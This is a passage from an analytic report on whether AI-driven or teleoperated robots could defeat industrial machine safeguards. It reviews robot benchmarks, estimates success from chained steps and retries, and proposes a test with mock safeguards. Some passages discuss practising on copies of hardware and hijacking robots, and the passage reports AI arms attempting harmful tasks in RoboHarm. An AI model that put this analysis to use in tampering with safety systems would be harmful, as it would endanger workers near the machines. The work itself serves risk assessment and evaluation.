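Humanoids have also had some independent testing, though not on wiring. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on an outdoor event where IHMC Robotics' robot Alex followed spoken commands to walk through a field. A person then guided it by remote control through woods and over gravel. Alex picked up a small shovel and began to dig but failed to pour dirt into a bucket. It later collapsed, and people had to carry it away on a gurney. IHMC was still one of the competition's five winners.

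A single outing is weak evidence of how often Alex falls, and rough ground is harder to walk on than a factory floor. IHMC's Robert Griffin also said that the Army's individual requirements were beyond current technology. Still, away from its usual surroundings, the robot had trouble using a simple tool and staying upright. Both problems would matter if someone sent a legged humanoid to a distant cabinet.

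### What general models do on the first try

NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, its newest general robot model, in November 2026. The model predicts the video that the robot's cameras will record over the next few seconds and the movements that would produce it, and the robot then carries out those movements. Most of its training data is head-mounted camera video of people at work (about 403,000 hours, compared with 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots).

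Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that, without demonstrations, Nvidia's GR00T 2 model succeeded in an average of 40% of attempts across 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. One demonstration per task raised this to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and the fine-tuning took about 30 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

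This is a big change from NVIDIA's earlier models. The company fine-tuned *GR00T N1.5* on 1,000 teleoperated episodes to prepare it for one humanoid. It had yet to make the model generalise fully to new actions and surroundings without demonstrations, and left that to future work.

According to Infobae, which cites the technology site TechRepublic, NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks behind the new figures from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. This selection guarantees a high five-demonstration average. It probably also raises the first-try average, because tasks that are easy to learn tend to be easier without practice. Nguyen and colleagues' tests with improvised tasks gave far lower success rates. GR00T 2 may be better than the systems they tested, but the tasks are too different to show by how much.

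Success rates also varied widely around the 40% average. Without a demonstration, GR00T 2 failed every attempt at 10 of the 50 tasks, so it averaged about 50% on the other 40, if each task had the same number of attempts. Retrying is therefore useful on some tasks but may not help on those where the model makes the same mistake every time.

NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 with a reasoning program that splits a job into steps, checks progress and decides what to do next. According to the Russian report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), this system connected five network cables to a switch in 19 of 20 runs and plugged five chargers into sockets in all 20. The cable result gives a lower bound of about 78% on the success rate for connecting all five. If the connections were equally difficult and independent, each one succeeded about 99% of the time.

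This is one of the best results so far for connecting several plugs in a row, but the report doesn't include how much the model was trained on these plugs, so the result can't be treated as a first try. NVIDIA also ran the test itself. Ma and colleagues' tests are still the strongest evidence for unfamiliar connectors.

The reasoning program helped with longer jobs in general. With scattered parts, the combined system assembled three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, while GR00T 2 without the program managed 71 to 84. But the program is slow. In a rubbish-sorting task, the robot waited an average of more than seven seconds between decisions. That delay may not matter when a robot is removing a cover, but it would be far too long when a safety controller allows only a moment to complete a step.

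According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledge that GR00T 2 has no sense of touch and sometimes misses small errors, such as a screw that is only half turned. If the robot missed such an error while removing a guard, the guard could stay attached.

Robots did much better when the reasoning program marked where to grip an object and where to put it. Success on short pick-and-place movements rose from 40% to 92% on one robot and from 30% to 70% on another, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' soldering results. A person could presumably provide such marks too, with much less work than steering the arm. Someone who knows which terminal matters could therefore make up for a robot's poor understanding of a cabinet without full teleoperation.

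### Whether the robot could practise on its target

If a robot can learn a task from three minutes of demonstrations, its first-try success rate may not matter much. Someone assessing a planned act of tampering should then give more weight to GR00T 2's 95% success rate after five demonstrations than to its 40% without any. Physical Intelligence's and Kernbach's robots each needed more than an hour of demonstrations or practice for a single plug. NVIDIA plans to release GR00T 2's trained model and training method in December 2026, so outsiders should be able to try short fine-tuning themselves.

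Practice could improve a robot's results if the planner can get a copy of the equipment. Many connectors, switches and covers are standard products that a robot could practise on in a workshop. The practice might not transfer fully, because the installed part may be dirty, sit at a different height or have other cables in front of it. The simulated test that Gao and colleagues describe shows how badly a change of camera viewpoint can affect a model with one fixed camera. The estimate for a rehearsed robot should therefore fall between its workshop score and its first-try score, depending on how closely the copy matches the installed equipment.

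Simulation can replace some physical practice. *Practice Makes Precise*, an NVIDIA announcement (Docca, 2026), mentions aligning gears and connecting cables among the delicate tasks that researchers now teach robots in simulation. The planner would still need to know enough about the target to simulate it. *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (eWeek, 2026) describes a contest with 526 teams that moved beyond simulation because of concern about how well such systems perform in the real world.

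Practising on the installed device makes much less sense, because if a person uses the robot to demonstrate the complete act of tampering, the first success already defeats the safeguard. Four more demonstrations would be useful only if the robot were going to repeat the job later or on other machines of the same kind. Demonstrating separate movements, such as reaching for a plug without pulling it, would avoid this problem but leave out the contact that makes the task difficult.

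Trial and error on the installed device is riskier still. A failed attempt can stop the machine, and repeated attempts can damage the parts, as they did on Kim and colleagues' production station. A person or a machine also has to put the parts back after each attempt and judge whether it worked.

NVIDIA's ENPIRE project automates some of this labour. Rambler's *Роботы Nvidia научились сами устанавливать видеокарты в материнские платы* describes eight AI agents with access to a fleet of robots and a single instruction to solve the task as quickly as possible and without errors. The agents look for visual cues, try new movements, read articles online and discuss their results. In a demonstration video, one robot hands a graphics card to another, which inserts it into a motherboard. The robots also learned to trim zip ties, and they found solutions faster when more of them worked at once.

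ENPIRE reduces the need for human trainers, but it requires several robots and a supply of parts to practise on, so it suits a well-equipped organisation that prepares in advance. A single robot working on an unfamiliar cabinet has none of these advantages, so the first-try results still apply to it.

A robot may also get the practice through its ordinary work. One that regularly connects test plugs, replaces sensors or opens cabinets for maintenance repeats many of the movements that tampering requires, on real equipment and with authorized access. If a safeguard elsewhere at the site uses the same connectors or fasteners, the robot would already have done much of the preparation for tampering with it.

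## Whether the separate skills add up to a completed act of tampering

The best results for inserting plugs, removing screws and moving around a site come from different robots. Ma and colleagues' arm inserted unfamiliar connectors but had no camera, and Ishikura and colleagues' unscrewing robots couldn't leave their cell. To defeat a safeguard, one robot would have to do all the necessary work on one machine. The claim that a robot could do this rests on five premises:

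1. The robot can reach the safeguard and recognise the right part.
2. It can carry out each action on unfamiliar equipment.
3. It can chain the actions and recover from errors.
4. The result disables the safeguard and doesn't trip it.
5. The robot finishes in the time available.

A completed act of tampering requires all five premises to hold, so its chance is the chance of the first premise, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these chances were 80%, the whole act would succeed about 33% of the time. The premises matter more for some jobs than for others. Holding down a button on an open panel requires almost no chaining of skills, whereas making a connection behind a cover with a dozen screws requires a lot.

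### Reaching and recognising the part

An arm bolted beside a machine may already have the safeguard within reach. For a robot that has to travel, some of the best evidence that it could get there comes from a simulated test in November 2026. Laurente-Ticong describes the test in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nine general-purpose AI models wrote code to direct a virtual Unitree G1, a legged humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. After five practice runs per task, the models faced new room layouts and lighting. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse.

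The models did much worse when the robot had to pick something up. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across the ten tasks.

Unexpected obstacles in real buildings can also stop a robot. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* reports on six AgiBot humanoids that worked a livestreamed shift in a Shanghai shop. Together they completed 1,730 tasks, but the cleaning robot found a full trash can in its way, left the shop and didn't return. A robot on its way to a distant cabinet could fail for a similarly minor reason.

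Recognising the right part takes reading and reasoning, which general-purpose models do well. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra excelled at some of the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, while the strongest specialised robot models were more precise but worse at handling varied meanings. Rewiring a labelled terminal would take both abilities, so a robot might need one model to choose the terminal and another to move the wire.

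In an unfamiliar cabinet, the robot would probably also need a wiring diagram. The diagram shows which terminal belongs to which device, but usually not where that terminal appears in a camera image. The robot would have to match a symbol to a printed label and the label to a physical part, and it could choose the wrong part if the label is dirty or the diagram is out of date. RoboDojo's number tiles are only loosely related to this task. Researchers could test this matching skill without a robot by giving a model the diagram and photographs of a cabinet and asking it to point to the correct part. The result would be important because a robot can't tell by touch that it has chosen the wrong terminal.

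### Doing each action on unfamiliar equipment

Ma and colleagues' results with unfamiliar connectors are the best support for the second premise. But a person had already located the socket and put the plug in the gripper, and other robots do badly even when only the layout changes.

*GaP* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) measured the effect of layout in simulation, with 100 attempts per condition. The π0.5 model put the right grocery item in a basket 96% of the time when everything was where it had been during fine-tuning, but only 20% of the time when the researchers moved the items and the basket. Another robot model, MolmoAct2, fell from 97% to 20%. A robot would face a bigger change in an unfamiliar cabinet, because the objects in this test stayed the same.

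GaP, the researchers' own system, succeeded in 97% of attempts with the rearranged items. However, it relies on a known, fixed workcell and on 3D models of the objects supplied in advance. Someone planning to tamper with a standard product might be able to supply the same information.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that general robot models still needed fine-tuning to perform their best on harder tasks, and that no approach was reliable enough at those tasks for widespread commercial use. GR00T 2 can be fine-tuned quickly, which makes the need for fine-tuning less of a limitation, but only where the robot can practise beforehand.

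There is little or no measured evidence that robots can release a latch on an industrial plug, free a wire from its clamp, or move a sensor and refasten it. If a job requires one of these actions and the robot can't do it, the robot can't complete the job, however good it is at everything else.

### Seven insertions in a row

GaP's cable test gives unusually direct evidence on whether a robot can chain steps together, because the results include both single steps and complete runs. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist had to plug a USB-C cable into ports in a bank of seven and unplug it after each insertion. The instructions specified either a single port or a series, such as all the ports in ascending order.

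Language models wrote the robot's program before the test. One model split the instruction into parts, and others assembled each part from ready-made skills. The program was correct for all five kinds of instruction, and the robot used no language model while it was working.

For each insertion, the arm used a camera to line up with the port, then touched the surface. If the plug didn't go in, the arm tried other positions 2 mm apart within a square centimetre. It counted an insertion as complete once the plug was more than 6 mm deep under a push of 30 newtons. The arm later pulled the plug out with a gentle wiggle, so this is also one of the few tests of unplugging. However, a USB-C plug has no latch, and the robot evidently held the cable throughout.

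The robot succeeded in 121 of 130 insertions. It managed 32 of 35 insertions in both ascending and descending order, but finished 2 of 5 complete runs in ascending order and 4 of 5 in descending order.

If each insertion succeeds with probability 32/35, or about 91%, seven in a row succeed with probability (32/35)⁷, or 53%. The observed rates of 40% and 80% lie on either side of that prediction, but five runs are far too few to tell them apart. The prediction is also uncertain. The two orderings together had 64 successes in 70 insertions, which is compatible with a true rate of 83% to 96%, and so with a 26% to 75% chance of seven in a row.

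The calculation assumes that the insertions are independent, so that a failure at one port doesn't make a failure at the next more likely. The descending runs cast some doubt on this, because four of the five were perfect and all three failures happened in the remaining run. If three failures fell at random among 35 insertions, they would all land in the same run only about 3% of the time.

The failures that Chen and colleagues describe could easily cluster. Shadows and changes in lighting sometimes kept the camera from finding a port, and a wrong depth estimate could leave the plug only partly inserted. A shadow that hides one port may well hide its neighbour. For a given average success rate, clustering raises the share of perfect runs because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. It also makes retries less useful, since the cause of the first failure is probably still there.

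### What a retry is worth

If the robot could retry each failed insertion once, and the retry worked as often as the first attempt, it would fail at a port only 0.7% of the time. Its predicted chance of completing all seven insertions would rise from 53% to about 95%. The table shows how much this chance depends on the consequences of a failed insertion.

| Assumption about a failed insertion | Predicted chance of completing all seven |
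|---|---|
| No retry | 53% |
| One retry, as likely to succeed as the first attempt | 95% |
| One retry, which succeeds half the time | 74% |
| One retry as good as the first attempt, but half of all failures end the job | 72% |

The 95% is probably too optimistic even for USB-C. Each insertion attempt already searches many positions, so the robot has made the easiest retries before it records a failure. If the camera's first estimate is off by more than the search covers, repeating the same search will fail again. A useful retry would have to change something, such as the camera's position, to get a clearer view.

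A failed contact in a safety circuit may also do harm, unlike a failed push against a USB-C port. A wire that touches the wrong terminal can cause a short circuit, and a controller that monitors two channels can register a flickering contact as a fault. If the machine then stops, the robot cannot try again, and the prediction without retries applies.

The steps of a tampering job also depend on one another, unlike the seven ports. The robot could fail at one port and still go on to the next, but a robot that leaves one screw in a cover can't lift the cover to reach the wiring. This dependence doesn't change the chance that every step succeeds, but it makes partial progress worth much less.

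### Planning and noticing failure

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps works reasonably well when a program tells the robot what to do next, but it can be far too optimistic when the robot has to work that out from a long instruction. *LADDER* (2026) tested this with 145 simulated tasks, each requiring the robot to put between one and ten objects in the right places. Longer tasks extended shorter ones in the same scene, so the individual movements stayed about equally hard.

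Given the full instruction, the learned policies succeeded in 85.4% of tasks with one placement. If each placement succeeded independently at that rate, they would have completed 73% of tasks with two placements, but they completed only 26.9%, and none of the tasks with five. Since the policies could make the individual movements, they evidently failed because they couldn't keep track of a list of placements.

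One remedy is to have a language model that can also interpret images direct the policy. It splits the instruction into steps, gives them to the policy one at a time and checks a camera image after each. In *LADDER*, this raised success to 58.4% for two placements and 8.3% for five. The second figure is well below the 33% expected if each placement independently had the system's 80.2% success rate for a single placement. One reason is that the system kept retrying an early step and ran out of time for the later ones, so retries can cause failure even when they do no damage.

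Better planning alone would not solve this. The same policies finished only 11.1% of the five-placement tasks even when the simulator supplied the correct steps and reported whether each was complete. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, used no learned policies. It chose from a set of ready-made movements, looked at a new image after each one, and completed 62% of all tasks. However, it had exact depth measurements from the simulator, which no real camera provides. The few systems tested on two real robots ranked in the same order as they did in simulation.

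Checking for failure is harder for language models than planning. The benchmark also tested ten models with questions about the robot's progress in still images. The best two wrote a correct plan for 93.1% of scenes, but no model got the position of every object right in more than 70.8% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised 97% of unfinished steps as unfinished, but only 59% of finished steps as finished. GPT-6 Astra recognised 71% of finished steps, but wrongly judged about one in seven unfinished steps complete.

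Both kinds of error would matter in tampering. If a robot marked an unfinished step as complete, it would have the kind of false record that Allen and colleagues found. It might also grip a sound connection again and loosen it after wrongly marking it as failed. These tests used tabletop objects in plain view. A camera often can't show whether a wire makes good electrical contact, so a robot would need a force reading or an electrical measurement to check.

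Longer jobs are harder still. *Robots' Last Exam*, a set of simulated tests first released in November 2026, includes 16 complete jobs in settings such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. None of nine leading AI models completed any of them while controlling a simulated two-armed humanoid, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, a Vietnamese news report. The best model completed five when free-floating grippers and a movable camera replaced the body, so the limits of a real body, such as arms that can't bend in every direction, seem to account for some of the difficulty. On short tasks with the scene already prepared, the best model completed 46 of 80.

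Zero successes in sixteen attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%, and serving drinks is a different task from opening a cabinet. But the result agrees with a broader assessment in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which ranks robots by the scope of work a person can delegate to them. It concludes that current systems can complete single tasks but have only begun to manage workflows, in which several tasks depend on each other. Unscrewing a cover, finding a terminal, making a connection and checking it would be such a workflow.

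Chaining therefore looks much more plausible for a planned job with a fixed program than for a robot that works out the steps as it goes. Neither approach has a measured run that combines different actions, such as unscrewing followed by unplugging. GaP repeated the same step seven times, and LADDER's steps were all placements.

### Disabling the safeguard without tripping it

The German cases are the main support for the fourth premise, because workers in those cases kept their machines running after fairly simple manual work. If a control only has to be held down, the electrical part of the tampering is trivial.

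A robot can perform every movement correctly and still stop the machine, because safety circuits respond to electrical signals and their timing. Robot studies usually score something else, such as how far a plug has been inserted. GaP also scores insertion depth, and partial insertion was one of its three main kinds of failure. Even the resistance measurements at Neuromeka's soldering station showed only whether the connection conducted, not whether a safety controller would have accepted it.

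Mistakes matter less when the machine is already switched off, because there is no running process to interrupt. But a controller can test its circuits before it allows a start, and the plausibility checks described earlier can reveal a false signal hours later, when the robot may have left and be unable to correct its work.

To support this premise, researchers would have to record what the circuit does during and after a robot's attempt. A success rate for inserting a plug can't be converted into one for defeating a safeguard, because nobody knows what fraction of mechanically successful attempts would also produce the signals the controller requires. That fraction could be close to one for a simple switch and close to zero for a coded sensor with two monitored channels.

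### Finishing in the time available

Robots look fast enough for the physical part of the work. GaP's robot needed about 35 seconds per port, including the search and the withdrawal, and roughly four minutes for all seven. Removing a dozen screws would take less than a minute at the pace of Ishikura and colleagues' cell, or six minutes at 30 seconds per screw. Either way, the total is within the average time human tamperers needed in the German cases.

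A mobile robot's battery would also last long enough. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German institute for production engineering, ran a Unitree G1 for 1 hour and 49 minutes on one charge in a typical mix of standing and walking.

Thinking time is the bigger obstacle for a robot under the direct control of a general-purpose AI model. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. LADDER's 62% doesn't account for these delays, because its simulation stops while the model computes.

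Software changes can shorten the delays. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve, a company that tests robot AI, in which Astra used real arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After the company let it send several commands at once and adjust the arm's speed, it succeeded in all 10, with a median of four minutes. That is still 80 seconds per bottle, and at that pace a job with fifteen steps would take 20 minutes.

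Taking 20 minutes may not matter at night in an unstaffed plant, but on a busy production line somebody would probably notice much sooner. Two-channel monitoring allows far less time for certain steps. The evidence that robots can make the individual movements is good, but none of these experiments timed a complete act of tampering, so their ability to do the whole job is untested.

### When a person controls the robot

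Teleoperated robots need separate treatment because the operator can read the drawing, choose the terminal, plan the steps and notice most visible mistakes. The robot then largely doesn't need to recognise parts, adapt its software to unfamiliar equipment or chain actions by itself.

A remotely controlled robot still has to get to the cabinet and fit its arms inside. Remote control alone also doesn't keep a legged robot upright. Alex, the humanoid that Military Times saw collapse at the Army competition, had a human guide for part of the course.

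The second premise now depends on the hardware, and Kim and colleagues' demonstrations support it for flexible cables, even without force feedback. A person may recover from a mistake more cleverly than software would, but can't undo a fault that has already stopped the machine.

The fourth premise still holds almost entirely, because the safety circuit responds the same way whoever moves the wire. A knowledgeable operator would choose a better target than a robot acting on its own, but would still face coded parts and monitored channels. The operator avoids an AI model's long pauses but works more slowly through the robot than by hand, and video delay would make precise contact harder.

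Someone other than the authorized operator could also teleoperate a robot. When Fraunhofer IPA tested the G1, it found a Bluetooth weakness in the robot's software that let attackers take complete remote control. The weakness has since been fixed, but it shows that an outsider might not need to bring a robot to the site. An intruder who took over one already there could use its reach and grip, within their limits.

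Most of the evidence needed here would be easy to collect, because an experienced operator could attempt complete jobs on mock equipment with a robot already on sale.

### Existing tests

Robocurve's RoboHarm is close in purpose to a tampering test because it gives robots tasks that a safe robot should refuse. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes 300 trials with a pair of real arms that cost $2,999 each. The five tasks include putting a screwdriver into a toaster and placing a power bank in a pot of water, but none involves a machine safeguard.

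The test measures willingness separately from ability. Among the trials each model attempted, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80 and MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. The tasks are short and the objects are in plain view, so the results are some evidence that general-purpose models can carry out simple hazardous actions on real hardware, but very little evidence about whether they can handle screws and wires.

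Two institutes announced benchmarks of general ability for humanoids in 2026. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* proposes a compact set of movement and handling tasks that any commercial humanoid should manage. The tasks require a little reasoning and include work in confined spaces, which is relevant to tampering inside cabinets. RoboHorizon's *NIST Unveils New Benchmark to See if Humanoid Robots Are Actually Useful* (2026) lists stairs, ramps, turning knobs, using tools, carrying a tote through a doorway and planning a task with several steps.

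The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who says that without an agreed measure, marketing videos have filled the gap. NIST's proposed benchmark would help, but manufacturers may test their own robots, and NIST intends to publish combined results showing the state of the art.

Fraunhofer IPA tests robots for manufacturers and buyers in six areas: basic abilities, complex abilities, cleanroom suitability, functional safety, cybersecurity and energy use. The tests of complex abilities cover stairs, obstacles, reaction speed, and precision of movement and force. The functional safety tests assess whether the robot endangers people, for example by hitting them. The G1 could strike with more than 500 newtons, far above the permitted limits. That hazard is separate from whether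 a robot can defeat another machine's safeguards.

| What a tampering test needs | NIST's proposal | Fraunhofer IPA's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the equipment | Movement and work in confined spaces | Stairs, obstacles and ramps |
| Handling and tools | Knobs and tools, according to RoboHorizon | Grip force and precision; no tool task named |
| Wires and connectors | None in RoboHorizon's list | None named |
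| Equipment the robot hasn't seen | No, NIST will publish the designs for training | Not stated |
| Independent testers | Optional | Yes |
| Published failures | Combined results only | Selected findings for the G1, with a database planned |

A robot that did well on both benchmarks would be more likely to satisfy the first premise, and perhaps part of the second. But neither benchmark would show whether the robot could complete a sequence of electrical work or keep a safety circuit from tripping.

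### The missing test

A direct test would use mock safeguards built from ordinary commercial parts and mounted in realistic cabinets, with no mains power or machine connected. A small battery-powered recorder could log whether each circuit kept its normal signal, opened or registered a fault. Scorers could then distinguish a defeated safeguard from one that would have stopped a machine, which they can't do from camera footage alone.

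The organisers would have to choose hardware that varies in the features that NIST's work on assembly tests lists as affecting how long people take, including the size and symmetry of parts, mechanical resistance, obstructed access and blocked views. Varying these one at a time would show where a robot starts to fail. Some units should need a single action and others a sequence, so that the organisers can compare the measured result for a sequence with the result predicted from its individual steps.

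The robots should not have seen the hardware before, and nobody should tune their software on it. Developers could know the general kind of task and practise on other equipment. The organisers would need to replace the units regularly and keep the current ones private, because a published design soon becomes training material. A second round could allow practice on an exact copy, to measure what a well-prepared planner could achieve.

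For comparison with the autonomous robot, people would do each job twice, once by hand and once by controlling the same robot themselves. If they succeeded by hand but failed when controlling the robot, the fault would lie in its body, sensors or controls. If they succeeded both ways but the robot failed on its own, the fault would lie in its software.

The test would also need many attempts on many different units. Even if a robot failed all 60 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 5%, and someone with several robots or several nights to try might accept those odds.

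The organisers of a tampering test should publish the results of every attempt, including failures, retries and human help. RoboHarm is a good example. According to Tom's Hardware, Robocurve released logs and video of all 300 trials, including the 25 that ended because an arm overheated. A tampering test would have to disclose less detail. It could release success rates and types of failure without the steps that defeated a particular product.

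*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests achieve at most two of three aims: realism, broad participation and proof that everyone did the same task. The project's planned tasks include handling cables. It checks results centrally, and a test of tampering with safeguards could do the same, but the test hardware would have to stay with trusted laboratories to remain unfamiliar.
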